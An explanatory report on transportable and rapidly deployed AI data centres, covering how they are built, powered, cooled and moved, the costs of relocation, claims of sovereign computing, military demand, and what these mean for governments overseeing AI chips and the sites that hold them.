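# Transportable and rapidly deployed AI data centres, and what they mean for the oversight of AI hardware

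## Why oversight of AI has relied on large, fixed buildings

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of specialised chips for developing and running AI. The largest use as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Governments and researchers who want to know who is developing powerful AI have looked mainly at this hardware, and many of their proposals start from the buildings that hold it. Manufacturers now also sell AI computing in factory-built units that travel by lorry or ship and start work within weeks or months. These units can be moved again after they are installed, which makes it harder to oversee AI by monitoring buildings.

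### Chips, operations and megawatts

The chips are AI accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American firm Nvidia. AI accelerators are used for training and inference. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and for a leading model it occupies thousands of chips or more for months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips for inference, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the general case for overseeing AI through its hardware. Popular services run a great many copies, so inference takes up most AI computing, even though a single training run uses far more computing than a single answer.

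A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ so much, researchers also convert hardware speeds into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI hardware from public sources, and its *Methodology* sets the unit at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, measured on the eight-bit numbers that most large training runs use.

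The IT load of a site is the electricity that its computing equipment draws, in kilowatts or megawatts. It excludes cooling and losses, which add 20 to 50 per cent at the sites Epoch AI covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the demand of 5,000 H100s, about 6 megawatts, to that of 5,500 American homes. One megawatt is therefore roughly the average demand of 900 homes, and can power something like 800 to 1,000 H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt, and a site with more power can have less computing capacity. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the largest IT load that Epoch AI knows of (1,037 megawatts) but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.1 million with 946 megawatts.

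### Modular, mobile, distributed, sovereign

These words often turn up together, and they describe separate properties.

A modular data centre consists of factory-built sections, whether or not anyone moves it after installation. *Could Modular Data Centers Solve AI's Power Crunch?* (Becher, 2026) describes sections that arrive with racks, power distribution and cooling already inside. A transportable unit is a modular data centre, or a section of one, that its owner can disconnect, carry to another site and restart. A mobile data centre is a transportable unit that its owner intends to move repeatedly during its working life. Some military modules are mobile in this sense. Distributed computing means several separate sites working on one task over a network. Sovereign computing is computing that a state, or an owner under its law, controls, but a claim of sovereignty may concern location,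 ownership, operation or the supply of parts. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that people used "sovereign" both for capacity located in a country and for capacity that a local company also owns.

Real sites combine these properties in different ways. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, is modular but stays in one place. Its builders put 5,400 Nvidia superchips into containers in six months. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which appears in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, is an ordinary fixed campus. It runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, so it is sovereign in a fuller sense than most sites given that label. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, all of them fixed. An army could own a truck-mounted unit and staff it with soldiers but still depend on an American company for every replacement chip.

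Most modular units stay where their buyers first install them. The fact that a unit was built in a factory is therefore a poor predictor of its dwell time, which is how long it stays in one place.

### Why regulators chose hardware

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Once someone publishes data or algorithms, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and no authority can recall the copies. Skill is hard to measure, and a free society has good reasons not to track people. The remaining input that authorities could oversee is computing power, which chips provide.

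Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why chips suit oversight. Chips are detectable, because training at scale takes thousands of them in one place with a great deal of power and cooling. Access to them is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip doing one person's work cannot do another's at the same time. Their capacity is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines for them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that accelerators need. Counting also works in practice, though not completely. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI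 chips worldwide to the company that owned them.

All this matters because computing power has been so important to AI. The computing that went into notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, and Sastry and colleagues put the total growth at a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

Lawmakers followed the same reasoning. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would reach that threshold in about six days at their rated speed, but no cluster sustains that speed, so in practice it would take a few weeks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 dealt more directly with buildings. It required companies to report the "existence and location" of any computing cluster above 10^20 operations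 per second in a single data centre, or around 50,000 H100s by Epoch AI's measure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European and American rules both relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check.

Overseeing AI through hardware gets harder over time because training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for the same result falls by about two-thirds each year. On that estimate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only a little over 1,000 in 2024, so an authority that wants to keep watching a given level of capability must watch smaller and smaller collections of chips. Computing is also only a rough proxy for danger, and monitoring it closely can threaten privacy or concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. For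 these reasons, Sastry and colleagues wanted to exempt small-scale computing altogether.

### From chips to buildings

An authority can oversee AI hardware by keeping a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip since it left the factory, or by finding and watching the sites that hold chips, which is called location-based monitoring. Location-based monitoring is attractive because companies have already sold millions of chips without a chain of custody, while satellites can photograph buildings without the owners' permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite pictures, infrared sensing and energy monitoring among the ways to find undeclared data centres.

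The approach rests on six assumptions, which its advocates do not always spell out.

1. Sites are large. Developers train and run advanced models in data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators, according to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, so an authority can leave small server rooms alone.
2. Sites are few. The 96 sites on Epoch AI's list in late November 2026 had a combined IT load of 15.1 gigawatts, and the institute put its list's share of the world's AI computing at 46 per cent in early December, with a wide margin of error (30 to 79 per cent).
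3. Sites are slow to build. A conventional data centre takes one to three years, which gives observers many months to notice the cleared land and read the permits.
4. Sites are visible from outside. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, taken together, distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse on a satellite image.
5. Sites are fixed. An inspector who counts chips at an address in March can expect to find the same chips there in September.
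6. Sites are under one state's law. The country where the building stands can demand records, send inspectors or cut the power, and everyone knows which country that is.

Transportable units weaken some of these assumptions more than others. How much they weaken the assumption that sites are fixed depends on how long a unit stays in one place. An inspector can treat a container that stays for five years much like a building, but one that leaves after three weeks may be gone before anyone has studied an image of it. Transportable units also weaken the assumption that sites are slow to build, because they shorten the warning period from years to months or weeks. This is true even of a unit that never moves again once it is installed. The assumption that a site falls under one state's law holds while the unit stays in the country, but fails once someone ships it across a border or places it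 on a military base abroad.

A containerised data centre is hard to spot because it is small, and its mobility adds little. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling, but the same chips would be just as inconspicuous in an office basement. A hundred such containers side by side would draw 10 megawatts and be hard to run without chillers and a substation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) places the recognisable footprint at about this scale, above 10,000 H100-equivalents.

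The other two features, being large and being few, would barely change if leading models were trained in transportable units. At a hundred H100-equivalents per container, Colossus 2 would fill about 11,000 containers. Denser modules would reduce the number of containers but wouldn't much reduce the electricity needed. The chips inside would still come from the same few factories as all the others.

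Some specialists doubted the value of watching sites well before containers entered the discussion. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips first. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that because most data centres hold no AI chips, a regime that inspects buildings would use much of its effort and political goodwill on sites unrelated to the agreement. They still want to monitor both chips and sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

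### Why mobility may not matter much

Frontier AI companies are building bigger campuses and show no sign of wanting to move their computers. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024.

Developers have good reason to train AI models on a single campus, because chips must constantly exchange partial results during training, and short, fast links do this far better than a long-distance network. The largest models that had been trained over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes, however, that a company with dedicated fibre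 could split a multi-gigawatt run across dozens of sites thousands of kilometres apart. Those would be substantial sites with permanent connections, and the same analysis says companies may still prefer a giant campus because it puts fewer constraints on training and needs simpler permits.

Cost also favours large, fixed sites. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. At that rate, a one-megawatt unit would contain about $26 million of computing equipment. If the owner writes it off over five years, each week on a lorry wastes around $100,000, on top of the cost of transport. Maintenance is another reason. Among tens of thousands of chips something is always breaking, and a campus can keep technicians and spare parts near the racks.

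Even if training did spread out, the number of owners might stay small. In the Transformer news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called fears about dispersed training overstated, because only around a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, however many sites they used. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, disputes the view that the giant machines are necessary.

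A company that trains its models openly seems to have very strong reasons to use a campus. Those reasons are weaker for a state that wants to hide its training, which may gladly accept the extra cost of spreading it across smaller sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a training run on 100,000 H100s is split across twenty sites of 5,000 each. If the split made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. The reasons for using a campus hardly apply to inference, because a few dozen chips can run a copy of a model that someone else trained on a campus, and that many chips fit easily in a container.

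## How a transportable AI data centre is built, powered and moved

A container of AI chips needs electricity, cooling, a network connection and firm ground before it can run. Makers advertise how fast they can build and deliver the container, but preparing the site often takes longer.

### In the factory

A unit starts as a steel frame or an empty container on a factory floor. Workers install the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers, and connect them to power, cooling pipes and each other. Nvidia's DSX POD, a containerised design announced in 2026, starts from a group of seven racks with about 17 kilometres of network cable between them, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'*. Units for harsh environments also need a well-sealed enclosure. Data Center Frontier's *Duos Pairs Mobile Power and Modular Edge Data Centers* describes a two-door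 entrance with filters that the American supplier Duos Edge AI patented to keep out dust and moisture.

AI racks use a great deal of power for their size. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) rates its AI Mod Pod, a 40-foot module, at up to 1.5 megawatts, based on racks drawing 400 kilowatts each, according to Computer Weekly's *First HPE datacentre modules set to land at Derbyshire AI site*. Each rack needs as much electricity as about 360 American homes, and four would exceed the module's limit.

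Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and air alone cannot remove that much heat from such a small space. Pumps therefore push liquid through metal plates on the chips. A heat exchanger then transfers the heat to a second loop of water, which carries it out of the box. In HPE's module, liquid does about two-thirds of the cooling and air does the rest. Removing 1.5 megawatts of heat takes about 36 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C.

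The power equipment is just as bulky. A transformer lowers the voltage of the incoming supply, switchgear cuts off faulty circuits, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) uses batteries to keep the servers running until backup generators start. The Korean company LG CNS puts the transformer, switchgear and UPS inside its AI Box but leaves the generators, a battery room and the chillers outside, according to Digital Today. HPE sells computing, power and cooling as separate modules. One 500-kilowatt power module from Schneider Electric weighs nearly 23 tonnes, according to *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, an industry study by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A one-megawatt computing module would need two.

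Before a unit leaves the factory, the maker runs it at its rated load and fixes what fails. Factory-built modules should pass more than 95 per cent of their inspection points without rework, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for work on a building site. But some operators and contractors told Bontigui and colleagues that unreliable modules needed repair crews on site, which used up the time saved by building them in a factory.

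### On the road

Road rules limit how large a transportable unit can be. In the United States, a load needs no special permit if it is at most 102 inches (2.6 metres) wide and the loaded lorry weighs at most 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes). That leaves about 22 tonnes for the module, so even Schneider's power module is slightly too heavy. Computing modules as wide as a standard shipping container (96 inches) can cross any state line without a permit, and can also fly in a C-17 military transport aircraft.

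Wider units have more room for racks and pipes but take longer to move. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists an IEEE Spectrum picture of pods 55 feet long and 12.5 feet (3.8 metres) wide. Pods that size would need oversize permits, which cost only $15 to $100 per state. But if a load is wider than about 16 feet, state engineers have to check the bridges along the route, which takes 7 to 21 days in each state.

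Moving a module a long way costs little. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that hauling a trailer 500 miles costs six or seven thousand dollars, and the Australian firm DXN ships small units from Perth to the United States. Damage is a bigger worry, because a module may suffer more mechanical stress on the road than in years of normal operation. Aligned Data Centers sent a three-megawatt module from Utah to Omaha and back with instruments on board to measure the forces. A lorry carrying a large UPS module tipped over in West Virginia on its way to a site.

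Insurers may refuse to cover more than one or two AI racks on a single trailer because the racks are so valuable. A unit with 40 racks would then need 20 to 40 lorries for the racks alone. An owner facing this limit ships the unit empty and sends the racks afterwards.

### At the site

While the factory builds the unit, a local crew prepares the ground, the power supply and the cooling. A simple concrete pad is enough for the units that Duos and LG CNS sell, according to *AI Ready Modular Data Center Slashes Deployment Time*, daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. A crane, which costs $5,000 to $25,000 a day, then lifts the unit into place. Crews bolt it down and connect cables, water pipes and a data link. The link is usually fibre, though Armada, a Microsoft-backed American maker, also equips its units for the Starlink satellite network.

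Then comes commissioning, the series of tests that shows whether everything works together. The tests have five main stages:

1. The maker tests the module in the factory.
2. A site crew checks it for damage and correct installation.
3. The crew switches on each system separately.
4. The crew runs each system under working conditions.
5. The crew runs all systems together and causes failures on purpose, for instance by cutting the power.

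Only the first stage of commissioning can take place in the factory, because the grid supply, generators and batteries are connected at the site. Commissioning a large data centre takes three to eight months. Some builders who promise a finished site in six to nine months meet that schedule partly by cutting these tests short, which leaves operators to discover faults later. An installation of a few containers has far fewer connections to check. Becher reports an HPE manager as saying that the operators of Isambard-AI in Bristol switched it on two days after delivery.

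### Products and their delivery times

Armada sells units under the name Galleon. Armada's *Galleon. Edge Computing, Redefined* lists a suitcase-sized model, a 20-foot container with three racks, a 40-foot container with five, and the megawatt-scale Leviathan. In August, Armada (2026) announced the much larger Orion, a six-module core that goes inside an existing building. Most figures in the table below come from the manufacturers.

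| Product | Size | Power | GPUs | Claimed delivery time | What must exist on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armada Leviathan | One megawatt-class module | Up to 1.77 MW IT load | Buyer's choice | Weeks to set up | Prepared ground, power supply |
| Armada Orion | Six-module core, 40 racks | 10 MW | Up to 2,880 | "Months from deposit" | A building, power supply |
| HPE AI Mod Pod | 40-foot module | Up to 1.5 MW | Depends on the racks | Seven to eight months | Power supply, separate power and cooling modules |
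| Duos high-density pod | Probably about 55 by 12.5 feet | 1 to 2.5 MW range | Up to 576 | 90 days; about six months in IEEE Spectrum | Concrete pad, grid power |
| LG CNS AI Box | One container | 1.2 MW IT load | Up to 576 | About six months | Generators, battery room, chillers |

These boxes hold far more than the 100 H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten thought a container could run without noticeable external cooling. A box with 576 current GPUs has more than five times as many chips, each faster than an H100. Cooling chips packed this densely requires chillers or radiators next to the box.

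The delivery times are hard to compare because each maker counts from a different point. Nvidia claims that a DSX POD can be running in 14 days instead of six months, but only at a site where power, cooling and network are ready. Armada promised that the Leviathan could be set up in "weeks", as Plautz (2025) reported at its launch in *These data centers can ‘plug and play’ into power plants*. HPE's seven to eight months cover assembly and connection. Duos Technologies (2026), the parent company of Duos Edge AI, promised to deliver its high-power pods in 90 days. It had established that figure with much smaller pods, of 300 kilowatts, and was still developing units of 1 to 2.5 megawatts, according to Baxtel.

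Vertiv, a large equipment maker, advertises time savings of up to 85 per cent, but only for the overhead power rails and the partitions around the racks. Bontigui and colleagues tested such claims by modelling a 50-megawatt data centre, and found that factory-built sections shortened the whole construction period by about 36 per cent. In their model, a conventional building took 18 to 24 months, a fully modular one 12 to 18, and one made of complete containers or prefabricated blocks about 12. Permits added another year or so in every case. Factory queues can also cause delays. Vertiv's modular products had lead times of more than 12 months in mid-2026, and transformers and switchgear could take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

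HPE has the best delivery record, with about ten projects of one to six modules each by its own count, including the working supercomputer in Bristol. Crusoe, an American cloud company, installed four of its one-megawatt Spark units at a site in Nevada. Duos has placed its small pods in Texas, Illinois and Florida.

The evidence for the newest and densest units consists mainly of orders. Fossefall, a Norwegian company, chose Armada in August 2026 to supply five Leviathans, and Armada says an Australian customer is deploying others. Duos has a contract for 2,304 Nvidia B300 chips, enough to fill four pods. The pods were being manufactured and the power modules were on order when the company announced the signing in March (Duos Technologies, 2026). LG CNS plans to put about 50 AI Boxes on a 2.7-hectare site in Busan, according to The Investor. The first of Korea's new modular AI data centres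 had yet to go online in early September, according to Money Today (2026).

### Where the electricity comes from

A data centre cannot open until its building, power and chips are all ready, and building it in a factory speeds up only the first. Power can take a long time to secure. In Dublin, Pure Data Centres Group could not get a grid connection, so it built its own gas-fuelled power plant with the engineering firm AVK. Computer Weekly's *Pure/AVK self-powered Dublin datacentre dodges grid constraints* puts the whole project at seven years, though most of the construction took two or three. The data halls are ordinary fixed buildings with a combined capacity of 54 megawatts, but containers of the same capacity would have needed the same power plant.

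The quickest way to get power is to choose a site where the grid already has spare capacity. Duos picked a site in Iowa with up to 10 megawatts of utility power. Nvidia and its partners planned to build about 25 small data centres of 5 to 20 megawatts each beside the substations of five American utilities, according to Climateer Investing's *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026), a repost from IEEE Spectrum.

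Generators can run a unit almost anywhere, as long as fuel keeps arriving. A 1.5-megawatt module uses 36 megawatt-hours a day, excluding cooling. A diesel generator burns roughly 10,000 litres to produce that much, so the site needs a tanker delivery every few days. Diesel suits emergencies and short deployments, while a unit that runs all year needs a gas pipeline or a fuel source on site.

Several makers aim their units at stranded energy, which is power that someone could generate but cannot sell, often because no suitable line connects it to customers. According to Dell's *Powering AI*, such sites typically offer between 15 kilowatts and 10 megawatts, which is too little for a large campus but about right for a few containers. In Cordova, a small city in Alaska, 20 to 25 per cent of the available hydropower goes unused each year. PCIM's *The grid can't keep up with AI* describes a modular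 unit that the company Greensparc placed there to use this surplus. However, Cordova's supply varies strongly with the season, and expensive chips lose money whenever there is too little water to power them.

Landfill gas is a steadier source of power, because buried waste gives off methane as it rots and engines can burn it to generate electricity day and night. The British company Carbon3.ai chose this source for its first site, on the former Erin landfill near Chesterfield in Derbyshire, where Valencia Energy already ran a gas-fired generating plant. Carbon3.ai obtained planning permission in November 2025 and planned to start operating in the second half of 2026, with no connection to the grid. The full site would have five HPE Mod Pods with Nvidia B300 chips, totalling up to 7.5 megawatts, and would employ six full-time and two part-time workers. Carbon3.ai wants to repeat this at around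 40 British sites, and Valencia, with which it shares some executives, owns about that many. A lorry could in principle move the pods elsewhere, but they would then need another power supply of the same size.

Batteries mostly bridge short gaps. Running a 1.5-megawatt module through fourteen hours of darkness on stored solar power would take 21 megawatt-hours, or four to five of the container-sized batteries that grid operators buy. Crusoe's Spark units in Nevada run on a 12-megawatt microgrid, a small local electricity network, at a site of the battery recycler Redwood Materials. Crusoe later announced an expansion to 24 units, which at about a megawatt each would need twice that capacity. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory are using what they call a supercomputer-in-a-box to test whether slowing or postponing computing jobs when an isolated supply runs short could replace most of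 the batteries.

### Where the heat goes

The need for cooling also limits the choice of site. The warm water from a module usually goes to dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, or to chillers, which work like refrigerators and use much more electricity. Dry coolers don't need a steady supply of water, but they work poorly when the outside air is nearly as hot as the liquid. Nvidia says its design may need additional mechanical cooling in extreme temperatures. Fossefall picked a cold inland site partly because the climate provides some of the cooling.

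Small sites tend to have less cooling equipment than large data centres and less room to add more. DDC Solutions, which supplies cooled rack enclosures, made this point when Duos chose its product for a campus in Columbus, Georgia. The enclosures remove heat from the racks but need chilled water from the site, so even a cabinet that looks self-contained can't be used in a car park without a chiller.

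Some owners look for a customer for the heat. HPE's water comes out at up to 45°C, warm enough for greenhouses or fish farms. Deep Green, a British company, heats a swimming pool in Greater Manchester from its 400-kilowatt site in Urmston and expects to save the leisure centre about £80,000 a year, according to DCNN's *Deep Green partners with Zendo on renewable data centres*. Supplying heat to a pool gives an owner one more reason not to move the container. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have a containerised design that can send its heat outdoors or to nearby buildings, and they expect installation to take about as long as getting the permits, according to the Western Cooling Efficiency Center's *Modular, Agile and Sustainable AI Datacenters*.

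### What a move costs

Becher lists relocation as an advantage of modular data centres, for instance when electricity prices change, but gives no example of an owner who has moved one. Apart from Aligned's test, the journeys described above were deliveries, so the cost of moving a working unit has to be estimated from the cost of each step.

The operators first transfer or stop the computing jobs and shut down the servers. Technicians drain the coolant, since liquid adds weight and can leak or freeze on the way, and then disconnect the power, pipes and fibre. They brace the racks or take them out. A crane loads the module and its power and cooling equipment onto perhaps three trailers. At the new site, technicians reverse these steps. They also flush the cooling pipes, refill them, remove trapped air and check for leaks. Then they repeat every commissioning stage except the factory test,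 and replace any parts that broke in transit.

If the second site is fully prepared and there are no wide loads, two weeks from shutdown to restart seems optimistic but possible. If the owner has to arrange new power and cooling, three months would be quick.

The biggest expense of a move is idle time, which Bontigui and colleagues estimate costs about $500,000 per megawatt per month in lost hardware value. At that rate, a one-megawatt unit would lose about $230,000 in two weeks and $1.5 million in three months. Hauling three trailers 500 miles costs about $20,000, and four days of crane hire add $20,000 to $100,000.

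Lost income can be even higher. Duos expects $176 million over three years from its contract, or about $1.2 million per pod per month across four pods. Lenders also have an interest in the hardware. The release *USD.AI Provides $98.1M Debt Financing to Support Duos Edge AI GPU Deployment* describes a loan secured on the chips and their contracts, equal to roughly $25 million per pod.

Given these figures, changing electricity prices, Becher's example, look like a weak reason to move. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a one-megawatt load uses about $58,000 of electricity a month. An owner who moved to a site with power at half the price would need eight months to recover the cost of the idle time from even a two-week move. Losing the power supply altogether is a much better reason to move.

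If each move takes *m* weeks and the unit then works for *D* weeks (the dwell time), it is idle for a share *m*/(*m* + *D*) of its life. This limits how often the owner can move it without losing too much working time.

| Dwell time | Idle share if a move takes 2 weeks | Idle share if a move takes 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 40% | 81% |
| 13 weeks | 13% | 50% |
| 1 year | 4% | 20% |
| 5 years | 1% | 5% |

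A commercial owner would be very unlikely to accept the upper rows of the table, but a state with something to hide might. If lost time were the only expense, the 30 per cent extra cost in Scher and Thiergart's example would cover a two-week move after every seven weeks of work, provided the next site was ready and the hardware survived the repeated journeys.

An owner can get computing to another place more cheaply than by moving the whole data centre. Since the servers account for most of the cost, the owner could ship only the racks and install them in a second set of boxes. An owner with several connected sites can shift computation between them without shipping anything. In Nvidia's substation project, for example, operators do this between small data centres when a substation is overloaded.

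### From permanent to often moved

The products differ greatly in how likely anyone is to move them. Factory-built parts of ordinary campuses are the least likely to be moved. Amazon's cloud division fits out its data halls with prefabricated sections 45 feet long, which cuts that stage of the work from as much as 15 weeks to two or three. The finished hall is as fixed as any other. Orion is also unlikely to be moved, since it needs a building around it and 10 megawatts of power.

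A crane could lift out the units that make up LG's planned campus in Busan, the supercomputer in Bristol and the Derbyshire pods, but their owners have invested in foundations, pipes and power for long-term use. A single Leviathan, Spark or Duos pod is less tied to its site, and its owner might move it once or twice, for example when a contract ends or a gas supply runs out. HPE also leases its Mod Pods, which could make a move to a second site more likely, because a leasing company has reason to find a new customer for a returned module.

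Units designed to be moved often are smaller. Armada offers its 20-foot and 40-foot containers for oil rigs, mines and defence missions, and can configure both to run air-gapped. The DUG Nomad, which cools its servers by immersing them in liquid, is meant for deserts, ships and cities, according to StorageReview's *Edge AI Anywhere*. A container like Armada's holds only three to five racks, so it needs less power and cooling than a megawatt-scale module and can be used in many more places.

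## Why states, armies and companies want computing they own and can place quickly

Buyers of modular units mostly want their own hardware, in a place they choose, within months. Sellers call this sovereign computing, a phrase that can mean several different things. Mobility can't be the main reason people buy the units, because most of them stay where a crew installs them.

### Four meanings of "sovereign"

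Fossefall's order of five Leviathan modules is a useful test of claims about location, ownership, operation and the supply of parts, because the company presents the project as sovereign in nearly all these senses. According to Armada (2026), the modules have a combined capacity of over 9 megawatts and should arrive by the end of March 2027. Fossefall wants to build more than a gigawatt by 2030, so this first order is about 1 per cent of its plan.

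The claim about location mostly holds, since Fossefall plans sites in Norway, Sweden and Finland. But a module in Sweden would fall under Swedish law, and Norwegian inspectors would need Sweden's consent to visit it. Fossefall and Armada refer to Nordic ownership, European terms and Norwegian terms in their joint announcement, so it is unclear whose sovereignty they mean.

Ownership is the easiest claim to accept, since Fossefall will own the GPUs. That could change if a foreign investor bought the company, or if a lender seized chips used as collateral for a loan.

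Fossefall will also run the computers. Armada will train and support local employees, so Fossefall will need some American help at first. How independent it becomes after that depends partly on the software, because a supplier that can update or lock the control software from abroad keeps some power over a machine that someone else owns.

The claim is weakest on the supply of parts. Armada builds the modules in Dublin, but it is an American company and designs them around an Nvidia reference architecture. American export rules still apply to Nvidia's chips abroad, and the United States can introduce licence requirements where there were none. If supplies stopped, the chips already in the modules would keep working, but Fossefall couldn't replace broken ones or buy the next generation.

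Most of the money will probably also go to the chips. Fossefall's contract with Armada is worth several hundred million Norwegian kroner (tens of millions of dollars), while the servers and networks for 9 megawatts would cost about $235 million at Epoch AI's estimate of $26 million per megawatt.

Many other projects have a foreign operator as well as foreign chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States, using public information. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Projects run by operators from the host country accounted for 11 per cent of investment across all projects.

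This matters because the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data, wherever they store it. A government can therefore pay for a data centre on its own soil and still leave the data in it within another government's reach. The figures are rough, since the data ends in 2024 and investment is only a proxy for computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. If all those operators were domestic, the domestic share would rise to 47 per cent, about equal to the American share. Fossefall would do well on this measure, because a company that only supplies hardware doesn't count as an operator.

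Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, sets a less demanding standard for the supply of parts. In October 2026 it made Armada its first certified supplier of modular data centres. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that sovereignty meant owning the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the data and the hardware, and "knowing where that hardware was built". An American agency can meet that standard and buy from suppliers at home, but a European or Gulf buyer could meet it and still have no way to get more hardware if the United States stopped selling. The two companies gave no customers, volumes or prices, according to the German market report *Palantir-Aktie in Grün*.

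### What armies want

An army near a front line can't depend on a distant data centre, because the enemy may jam, intercept or destroy the connection. Drones and other sensors can also produce more video than a satellite link can carry. Armies therefore want to process data close to where they collect it.

In July 2026 Palantir and Armada presented a data centre for combat zones, built into a standard shipping container, according to TechRadar's *Palantir debuts 'war' data center in a container*. It holds Nvidia B300 accelerators, storage, networking and cooling. Duos and Carbon3.ai chose the same accelerator for their commercial sites, so it is not a special military chip. In March, Palantir and Nvidia had published a design that uses servers with eight of these GPUs each. If an army has several containers and loses one, the others can keep working. But TechRadar found no independent public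 evidence of how well the containers perform in battle.

The evidence that smaller units can move is somewhat better. Armada took one of its Galleon containers to UNITAS, a multinational naval exercise, where it ran first on land and then aboard an American warship, the USS Cooperstown (Armada, 2025). The container processed data from several uncrewed vehicles and ran Microsoft servers for the Navy. This is one of the few reported cases of a working unit restarting in a second place, though Armada didn't say how long the move took. In a separate demonstration for the Secretary of the Army in Michigan, a Galleon processed live drone video without outside infrastructure.

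Demand seems real, although both accounts come from the seller and an exercise is much easier than a war. Armada says that American defence customers already use its systems, including at classified sites. Larger companies want the same business. Amazon's cloud division chose the arms maker Anduril as its preferred national security provider for a venture in mobile data centres, as Novelly reported in *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing* (2026).

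### Computing that "doesn't phone home"

Armada promises military buyers computing that can work without a network and that "doesn't phone home", meaning its software doesn't contact its maker, for instance to check a licence, report a fault or fetch an update.

A buyer can have good reasons to want a unit that works without outside connections. A unit that needs to check a licence online may stop working if someone cuts the cable. Radio signals can give away its position. Every outside connection is a possible way in for hackers, and a supplier that receives reports from a unit learns something about what its owner is doing. A foreign government could order the supplier to pass on those reports or switch the unit off.

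An air-gapped unit also needs a model that can run inside it. Developers of closed models usually keep the weights on servers they control, so customers have to send each question over a network. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it in isolation. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* presents this as an advantage for government agencies, which can also inspect and adapt such models. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that Palantir's offer for American agencies, based on Nvidia's open models, lets them train the models on their own data as well as run them, and keep the resulting weights.

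These features make oversight harder. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the cloud company knows who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, which is why Heim and colleagues wanted governments to use cloud companies as record-keepers and enforcers. An army or company that owns and operates its own container has no cloud company in between. If the container is also air-gapped, no outsider can check over a network what it is computing, where its chips are, or whether its owner has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model.

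An air-gapped unit can still keep records. Palantir says Armada's software continuously monitors power, cooling and computing. In an air-gapped unit those records would stay with the owner, but an inspector with a right of entry could read them on the spot. The owner might have falsified them, so the inspector would want to check them against something outside the unit, such as fuel deliveries or the electricity meter.

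Isolation has a drawback for the owner too, because when an unconnected unit breaks down, its work can't move to another unit. Armada also sells what it calls a Sovereign AI Grid, which connects many units so that important work never depends on a single site. An owner who wants both secrecy and a backup has to build a private network, which is expensive and gives an enemy something else to attack.

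### The attacks on Gulf data centres

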